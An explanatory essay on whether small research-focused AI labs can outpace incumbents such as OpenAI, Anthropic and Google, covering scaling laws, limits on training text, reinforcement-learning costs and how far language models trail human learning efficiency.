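# Can research-focused AI labs outpace incumbents? Scaling versus research breakthroughs

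## The two bets and what they disagree about

Research-focused AI labs, which the press calls neolabs, are young, privately funded companies that put long-term research ahead of products. Investors have backed dozens of them since 2024. Many of these labs expect the next large gains in AI to come from new ways of learning, especially methods that need far less data than present ones. The incumbents, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already have frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. They keep improving these models with much more computing power while doing research of their own. The question is whether a small lab can get ahead of them by finding a better method.

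Flapping Airplanes shows how unequal the two sides are in size. Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith founded the lab in San Francisco in late 2025, and it has no product on sale. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) gave its headcount as "a couple dozen people", a figure from Index Ventures, one of the lab's investors. Incumbents spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, the computation that goes into training, testing and running models. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own research-focused lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Patel cited public estimates that a company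 like OpenAI was spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone by late 2025. That is five or six times what Flapping Airplanes raised in October.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it in two main stages, starting with pre-training on a very large body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, on average about three quarters of an English word each. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the error is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is one half, 2.3 when p is one tenth, and close to zero when p is close to one. The average of these errors is the loss. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly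 in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model works through a problem, sometimes in thousands of steps, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, for instance by running code against tests, and the training program uses that one score to make every step of the attempt more or less likely in future. Sutskever told Patel that the plain form of RL is wasteful because the model learns nothing until it has finished, so a long attempt uses a lot of compute and yields little learning. A value function would shorten the wait by estimating partway through how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong, without playing out the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, though he thinks anything they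 can do is also possible without them, only more slowly.

RL also requires developers to choose which tasks to train on, whereas pre-training uses nearly all the text there is. Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, base these tasks on the public tests on which they want a new model to look good. He thinks this may be one reason why models pass hard exams but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

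### Saving data and saving compute

Sample efficiency (or data efficiency) is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach it. People often discuss the two together, but one can improve while the other gets worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how. A common approximation puts the compute of a pre-training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters goes once through 20 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 10⁹ × (20 × 10⁹), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose another method reaches the same loss from only 5 billion tokens of text, but needs a model twice the size and eight passes over the text. The model then processes 40 billion tokens and the run takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the new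 method uses a quarter of the data but four times the compute.

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on whether data or compute is scarce, and on who has more of the scarce one. If usable text runs short while chips become more plentiful, a method of this kind is valuable, especially to the companies with the most chips. Smith, of Flapping Airplanes, seems to expect something like this. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), he suspects that data-efficient models may be no cheaper to run and could even grow larger, and he cites the human brain as the precedent. A small lab would gain more where data is scarce at any price, as with a single company's specialised records, which the founders have named as a use.

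The lab's stated aims cover several kinds of saving. *Taking Flight*, the January 2026 announcement by the investor Index Ventures, says the lab was founded on the belief that models could be orders of magnitude more data-efficient, because people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data models use. By October, Stanciuc reports, the founders were also talking about getting more out of each chip, and Smith said the lab was writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips. Better chip software makes each calculation cheaper, but it does not change how many calculations or how much text a model needs. A lab could therefore build such software and sell it profitably without discovering anything new about how learning works.

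### Sutskever's periods and Sutton's lesson

Sutskever gave the best-known statement of the case for research in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then they realised that one recipe, pre-training, improved predictably. Researchers fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict loss from the size of the model, the data and the compute. Companies loved the recipe, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. More chips and text would bring some improvement, whereas money spent on researchers might bring none. He therefore calls roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks it is ending because text is finite and the scale is already so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything. He expects the next age to be one of research again,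 "just with big computers".

The periods overlap more than their names suggest. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026) points out that some researchers already felt something more was needed around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that reasoning models and tool use came later. Both arrived in the middle of the age of scaling. Sutskever describes a move during those years from scaling pre-training to scaling RL, and acknowledges that the line between scaling and "just using your resources" better has blurred.

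Within days he also narrowed his claim. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X that scaling the current technology will keep delivering improvements and that progress will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. Better models from more compute do not refute this narrower claim, since he predicts them too. The claim would be wrong if larger models, trained much as they are now, learned from as few examples as people do and applied what they learned as reliably.

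The argument for scaling is older. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then the gains levelled off and general methods that could use more compute overtook these programs. The general methods were massive search in chess, search combined with learning from self-play in Go, and statistical learning from recordings in speech recognition. Sutton's explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper, so over any period much longer than a single research project, the method that can use more of it wins. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use more compute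 without limit.

Advocates of scaling cite Sutton's essay because pre-training fits it well. The objective is simple, developers build in almost nothing about grammar or meaning, and results improve with compute. But research-focused labs can cite it too, because Sutton argued for general methods that use compute, and current language models may not be the last of these. Pre-training relies on what people have already written, which is a finite stock of human knowledge, and Sutton raised this doubt about language models in a 2025 interview with Patel. A method that needed less text and kept improving with compute would arguably follow his advice more closely than pre-training does. The essay does count against trying to save data by building in a lab's founders' ideas about how the mind works. A lab that does this risks the outcome Sutton described, an early advantage that disappears as compute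 grows.

### Where the main figures stand

Much of the public argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to the view that more scale and steady refinement will produce AGI. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you would expect AGI by 2026 or 2027. This is weak support for scaling, because the trend he was projecting already reflected new methods as well as more compute.

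Hassabis bets that AGI will take both scaling and innovation. "50% of our effort is on scaling, 50% of it is on innovation", he told the broadcaster Hannah Fry (transcript at Versolexis). He told the investor Harry Stebbings that the returns to scale are still very substantial, though lower than at the start (transcript at Versolexis). He put the chance that some breakthrough is still missing at 50/50. His candidates for the missing breakthrough include continual learning (the ability to go on learning after release), better memory, planning over long periods, and consistency, since a model can solve a problem in one wording and fail on it in another.

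Sutskever thinks the missing piece is more basic, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalization is performance on tasks unlike those in training. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100, and asks which will have the better career. He says current models are like the first student, but even more so. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, but mathematics and coding are too recent for that, and people learn them well too. He infers that people use some general principle of learning that machines still lack. He has views on what it is but declined to share them. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the principle harder to use. His argument gives some reason to believe that better learning is possible,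 but it doesn't show that it would be affordable on today's chips or that SSI knows how to do it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who used to work at Meta, goes further and regards language models as the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His new lab, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), promises technology that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Hassabis told Stebbings that he disagrees with LeCun. He considers it an open question whether anything else is needed, and he expects whatever is missing to be built on top of language models rather than replace them. The disagreement matters commercially because a company that already has a strong language model is much better placed if it only has to add a component than if it has to replace the whole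 model.

It is hard to establish how many researchers hold each view. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026 said "a large subset of top AI researchers" think that models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end and that the top companies dispute this, but it gave no count. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* also quotes John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, as saying "it's hard to know what we need."

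All of these people see value in research, and the incumbents do a great deal of it. Hassabis claims that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern industry. He is counting his own company's work, but the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, did come from Google. He also predicts that labs able to invent new algorithms will gain a growing advantage over the next few years, because developers have nearly exhausted the last set of ideas. The founder of a research-focused lab could make the same prediction, but Hassabis was talking about the three or four leading labs, which he believes are pulling away from everyone else. So the two bets differ on whether the largest gains will come from extending present methods or from replacing some central part of them, and on who will get those gains.

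### What it would mean to outpace an incumbent

A small lab could "outpace" the incumbents in three senses:

- *Reaching the frontier*: the lab trains a model that is among the most capable in existence at the time.
- *Leading the frontier*: its model is the most capable, by a margin that users or other developers would notice.
- *Forcing adoption*: the lab makes a discovery that incumbents then have to build into their own models, whoever ends up with the profit.

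A lab can produce important ideas without leading the frontier. Hassabis says Google produced most of the important ideas but still had to reorganise, "acting almost like a startup", to get back to the frontier. The research labs also have different aims. SSI's default plan is what Sutskever and Patel call a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with little or nothing on the market along the way, which makes most sense for a lab that expects to lead. Flapping Airplanes eventually intends to sell its technology so that other companies can run AI more cheaply, which is closer to forcing them to adopt its ideas.

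For a research-focused lab to get ahead through a better way of learning, and to stay there for a while, four things have to be true:

1. Scaling leaves something to be gained. More compute and data with existing methods do not soon deliver the same abilities anyway.
2. A large gain in learning efficiency exists. A small one will not do. As the investor Ashu Garg put it in the report that Mint carried, "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter."
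3. A small lab can find it, with the people and compute it has, before an incumbent does.
4. The lab keeps the advantage long enough to use it.

To lead the frontier by this route, a lab needs all four links. It can force incumbents to adopt its method without keeping its advantage, and by the time they have adopted it, the lab has usually lost exclusive control through a sale, a publication or a leak. A lab might reach the frontier without any discovery if it can raise enough money to follow known methods. The probabilities of the four links multiply, so someone who thought each was 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the whole chain at about 24%.

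## What more compute and data buy with existing methods

If existing methods keep improving fast enough with more compute, a lab that finds a better way of learning will have little to offer. The return on compute is best understood in pre-training, because of its scaling laws.

### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

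L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can be certain of the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from training runs, so the values hold only for the kind of model and text used in those runs.

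The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI noticed that the published formula gave a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The other two methods Hoffmann's team used gave about 20, the ratio it chose for its own large model, Chinchilla. The Epoch researchers recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and refitted the formula. They traced the mistake to two causes. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors of fit over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. It had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which made the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset.

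The early stop also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new extraction from the original charts, which gave a margin more than forty times as wide as the published one. The main finding, that developers should increase parameters and tokens in proportion, held up under both checks.

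With the re-estimated constants the formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.53. The second term is 482.01 divided by 10⁹ to the power 0.3478, and the third is 2085.43 divided by 2 × 10¹⁰ to the power 0.3658. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs 100 times the compute, and its predicted loss is 2.13. The table continues the calculation for two more hundredfold increases in compute.

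| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 |

Each step removes about 56% of the loss above E, so the absolute gain shrinks from 0.40 to 0.18 to 0.08. The last two rows lie beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained, so their values are correct only if the pattern continues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the pattern has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is an observed regularity and is not mathematically guaranteed.

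The correction changes the predicted loss most for large models. For the smallest model in the table, the old and new constants both give 2.53. For the model with 100 billion parameters, the old constants give 1.90 instead of 1.96, because the old value of E is 1.69 rather than 1.82. So the corrected formula predicts somewhat less improvement from scale.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Because loss is a logarithm, a fall from 2.53 to 2.13 means that the typical probability assigned to the token that actually comes next rises from about 8% to 12%. This difference multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model assigns the actual text a probability e⁴⁰ times as high, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

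Improvement is also uneven across tokens, which the average loss doesn't show. Better models gain little on text that almost any model can predict, such as the end of "once upon a time", or that none can, such as a stranger's telephone number. A model that learns to add gets better at predicting the few tokens that follow an equals sign, so its average loss barely changes. Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. In a hypothetical 50-step task, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% would raise its chance of completing the task from about 0.5% to about 61%.

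A small fall in loss can accompany large gains on some tests, but the connection is loose. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in one training technique. The model with the lower loss, 3.317 rather than 3.347, scored 10.2 points higher on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and 2.2 points higher on the science test SciQ, but it did better on only six of eight measures. At a much larger scale, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3's text was qualitatively better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts that the smaller model lacked.

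Researchers would like to forecast such abilities from small models, as they forecast loss. Some have found clean trends, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) concludes that such forecasts are unreliable. Known difficulties include abilities that appear suddenly and tasks on which larger models do worse. A developer who pays for a hundredfold increase therefore knows roughly what loss to expect, but much less about what the model will be able to do or what customers will pay for it. The standard example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvement was consistent with scaling laws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

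### The limit on human text

The formula also shows why running out of text would matter. Suppose a developer gives the 1-billion-parameter model 100 times as many parameters but no more text. The run takes 100 times the compute, as before, but the predicted loss is 2.24, compared with 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters and ten times the text. Even an infinitely large model would reach only 2.17 on the original 20 billion tokens.

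In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public human text exists, and they have since revised their figures. They started from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, about 7,000 bytes of text per page and about 4 bytes per token. Each figure is uncertain, so they simulated a range of plausible values and got a middle estimate of 510 trillion tokens for 2024, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

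They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is of little use for training, and they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without hurting performance much. Training on the same text several times also helps, up to a point, and they counted this as equivalent to having at most five times as much text. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, training sets would reach the size of the stock in about 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes slightly earlier if developers "overtrain", which means using a smaller model and more text than the formula recommends to make the model cheaper to run.

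In June 2026, Xu and colleagues still described compute as growing faster than the supply of text. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The upper part of that range is as large as the whole effective stock of human-written text, though the training data may include machine-generated text.

Developers have several ways round the limit:

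- *Repetition* stretches a fixed stock, though Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for having little distinct text grows as models get larger. The formula above has no term for this, so it fits badly when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.
- *Other media* add a good deal. Villalobos and colleagues put images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video at 1,350 trillion. How much video teaches a model about, say, contract law is another matter.
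- *Text outside the indexed web* is plentiful. The same authors estimate 3,100 trillion tokens for the web as a whole, including pages that search engines do not list, but much of this is not open to developers.
- *Synthetic data* is text that models produce themselves. It needs some check on quality, or the new text will contain the old model's mistakes.

A program can check quality most easily in mathematics and coding, where it can mark an answer right or wrong. Patel describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation because the grader picks out the attempts worth learning from. This only works if the model already has some chance of finding the solution. He says developers give it that chance by paying for worked examples and grading criteria from at least hundreds of experts per skill. On this account, RL has replaced part of the demand for web text with demand for compute and specialists'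 time, and large companies can pay for both.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put more and more compute into RL and into longer chains of thought, which a model writes out at run time before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, used both. Toby Ord says in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training had by then stalled. Sutskever was less definite in November 2025. He told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training, and that developers reportedly spent more compute on RL than on pre-training.

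RL has its own scaling curves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues tested models on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R as a function of the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the pre-training formula.) The pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Some levelling off is inevitable on a fixed set of problems because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. Developers can respond by moving to harder problems.

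These curves are less useful for planning than the pre-training law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, both extrapolate reliably, but only up to twice the compute. Their predictions for coding and planning tasks are more erratic. They therefore offer little guidance to a company deciding whether to spend ten times as much on RL.

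#### Ord's estimate of the cost

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, estimated how the gains from more RL training compare with the gains from more compute at run time. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more compute at run time, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as the same increase at run time, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord also checked this against later models. OpenAI's next model in the series, o3, used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it, as he would expect from the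 charts.

He then compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step at run time takes about 1,000 times more run-time compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as run-time reasoning, so matching the step with RL would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord says one reason is that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

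RL has still been a good investment, because developers started from almost nothing. Ord illustrates this by supposing that o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pre-training and o3's added 10%, a tenfold increase that hardly changed the total. Such increases are no longer cheap once RL costs as much as pre-training, which seems to have happened with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Another tenfold increase from there would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which cheap RL scaling would be over and most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning.

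A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. In an early example, the gains depended on chains of thought about 30 times as long, which cost about 30 times as much to produce.

#### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible could cost $500 two years later.

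Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one. Reasoning that took a lot of compute at run time becomes training data for the next model. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Falling prices also don't help anyone who wants the best model on the day it comes out.

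Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure is fragile. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and better RL methods can make the slope steeper. In one comparison, at much smaller scale than o1, an improved method more than doubled it. If the slope of OpenAI's line doubled, Ord's figure would fall from 10,000 to 100. The estimate therefore describes how RL worked at one company around 2025 and gives little reason to think that RL must always need this much compute.

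### The record since 2023

The best models are improving faster than before. If scaling had run out, their progress should have slowed or stopped. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and estimates the pace since then at about 15 points a year.

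Scores rose even more on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that problem set. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% on 50 problems when the tier launched in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in this tier, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different problem sets, and faulty problems may have lowered early models' scores a little, but they cannot explain most of the rise.

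These results rule out a plateau up to September 2026. They do not show that more compute produced the gains, because developers changed their data and methods in the same years. The causes are also hard to separate in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be wrong to credit such a gain entirely to the method or entirely to scale. Sutskever's suspicion that developers choose RL tasks with public tests in mind applies here too, since the index consists of tests.

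A small lab has little reason to care which cause was larger, because either way its method has to beat the models its competitors will have when the method is ready. If the frontier rises 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a lab that needs two years would face models scoring 30 points higher than today's, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Would a hundred times more transform everything?

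Sutskever offered no calculation for his judgement about another hundredfold increase, but the scaling law gives it some support. Going from the third row of the table to the fourth lowers the loss by only 0.08, a fifth of the reduction from the first step. It still removes 56% of the loss above E, as every step does. Whether the returns look poor therefore depends on whether ability tracks the absolute fall in loss or the share of the loss above E that is removed. This probably varies by task and cannot be determined from the pre-training formula.

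By Ord's figures, a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute is roughly what separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 and GPT-3 from GPT-4, and many people would call those steps transformative. Sutskever could reply that each step started from a much weaker model, and that GPT-4.5 improved as predicted without becoming a lasting part of OpenAI's product line.

There is probably enough text to increase pre-training compute a hundredfold once. Ord puts pre-training at about 10²⁵ FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter means about 6 trillion tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute would need about 58 trillion tokens, well within the effective stock of 400 trillion. A second hundredfold increase would need about 580 trillion, more than the stock. Developers often train on more text than this ratio recommends, so the real margin is smaller.

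The best reply to Sutskever is that sceptics have too little evidence that returns from scaling are about to fail. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the opposing view as a hunch that so crude a strategy could not create superintelligence. After an earlier round of such claims, which followed Sutskever telling Reuters that everyone was "looking for the next thing", AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called it premature to declare model scaling dead. It took the industry leaders' changes of mind as a reason to distrust their forecasts in general, which would include optimistic ones. Progress has continued since November 2025, as Sutskever said it would, but this does not test his claim about a hundredfold increase in scale with the methods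 held fixed, because nobody has run that experiment.

### Hooker's case for diminishing returns

Sara Hooker goes further than Sutskever, saying in The Indian Express's *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* that "scaling laws are broken now" because enlarging the transformer no longer yields gains. She told Fortune (2026) that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year, for the same reason. She had earlier asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker worked at Google Brain and led research at Cohere before co-founding Adaption Labs, a research-focused lab that raised $50 million in February 2026 to build models that keep learning from use.

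Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* lists small models that beat much larger ones, according to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, she also credits much of recent progress to techniques that need little training compute, such as distillation and chain-of-thought reasoning, and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss.

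Work by Lourie and colleagues supports the last of these points well. The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence. Llama-3 8B is newer than Falcon 180B, and Meta trained it on far more text, so that comparison reflects improvements in data and methods. Testing whether size still helps requires keeping the data and methods the same. Llama-3 70B, the larger model in the same family, did better than the 8B version.

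In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern argues that "diminishing returns" should mean returns worse than the known scaling laws predict. Those laws already predict that each further gain will take more compute than the last. Showing that a law had failed would require training a larger model and finding its loss well above the curve. GPT-4.5 is a poor example of such a failure, since its improvement was in line with the curve.

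Hooker could accept this and still say that the advantage of size is shrinking. In a simulation that MIT Sloan describes, MIT researchers compared a model whose compute budget grew 3.6-fold each year with one whose budget stayed at $1,000. The gap between the two peaked after about five years and then narrowed steadily. A floor like E has this effect because a model close to it has little left to gain, while a weaker one can still catch up. But the gap in usefulness may not narrow along with the gap in loss, because a small fall in loss can matter a great deal.

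Hooker also objects that current models use too much compute on simple requests. She says in Hindustan Times' *Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models* that about 90% of requests are simple and that a model should reserve its compute for the hard ones. The criticism is reasonable for models that treat every question alike, but incumbents have already begun to act on it. OpenAI's reasoning models have settings for high and low effort, and GPT-5.2 achieved its saving on FrontierMath at the low setting.

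## How far language models are from human learning efficiency

For a research-focused lab to outpace incumbents, a large gain in learning efficiency must also be possible. The main reason to think it is possible is that people learn to speak, read and reason from far less language than models do. How much a lab could gain depends on the size of this difference and on what causes it.

### Counting words

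In "Bridging the data gap between children and large language models" (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. Training sets have grown since then. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11.7 trillion and 27 trillion words.

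It is harder to measure how much language humans learn from. BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears, puts that number at up to 100 million by about age 13. This is based on estimates of 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child at the low end might hear only 26 million by that age.

Adults have heard more, and they also read. A generous upper bound is hearing speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 20 years, which comes to about 1 billion words, or 1.4 billion tokens. A bound of 3 billion tokens, or 2.25 billion words, would cover even someone who spent every waking minute reading quickly.

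| Human learner | Words | Llama 3.1 had more by a factor of | Qwen3 had more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who hears little speech, to age 13 | 26 million | 450,000 | 1,000,000 |
| BabyLM's upper figure, to age 13 | 100 million | 117,000 | 270,000 |
| Generous upper bound, to adulthood | 2.25 billion | 5,200 | 12,000 |

A recent model like Qwen3 trains on about ten thousand times as much language as a person encounters, using the most generous human figure, and several hundred thousand times as much using the usual figure for children. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. This range fits the comparison with children, although its upper end requires either a child who hears very little or a model trained on far more text than Qwen3.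 The comparison with well-read adults gives a much smaller number.

A lab could build something valuable without closing the whole gap. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data. A model that matched Qwen3 with a hundredth of its text would still need about 2,700 times as many words as BabyLM's upper figure for a child.

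### Why a ratio of words is not a ratio of efficiency

These ratios would measure sample efficiency only if a model and a 13-year-old ended at the same level, which they don't. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, along with law, medicine, programming and more facts than any one person knows. It used some of its 27 trillion training words to learn this range of material. The child is ahead in other respects. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", and would not make some of the mistakes models make.

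BabyLM runs a fairer test by training models on about as many words as a child hears. These models learn much of English grammar, which weakens any claim that a model needs trillions of words for grammar alone. However, children learn a good deal more than grammar from the same amount of language.

Children also get information that a word count leaves out. Frank's possible explanations for the gap include the concepts children already have, the connection between words and what children see and do, and the social, interactive way adults talk to them. For example, hearing a parent name the cup they are reaching for teaches children much more than hearing a random sentence about cups.

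Yann LeCun roughly estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes of data through sight, assuming about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry 2 million bytes a second. Llama 3.1's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes at 4 bytes per token, so by this estimate the child has had nearly twice as much data.

But raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. Blind children also learn language well, and Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that they even use words like "look" and "see" sensibly. Sight probably helps children learn what words refer to, but it can't be the main reason people need so little language to learn from.

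### The computation of a childhood

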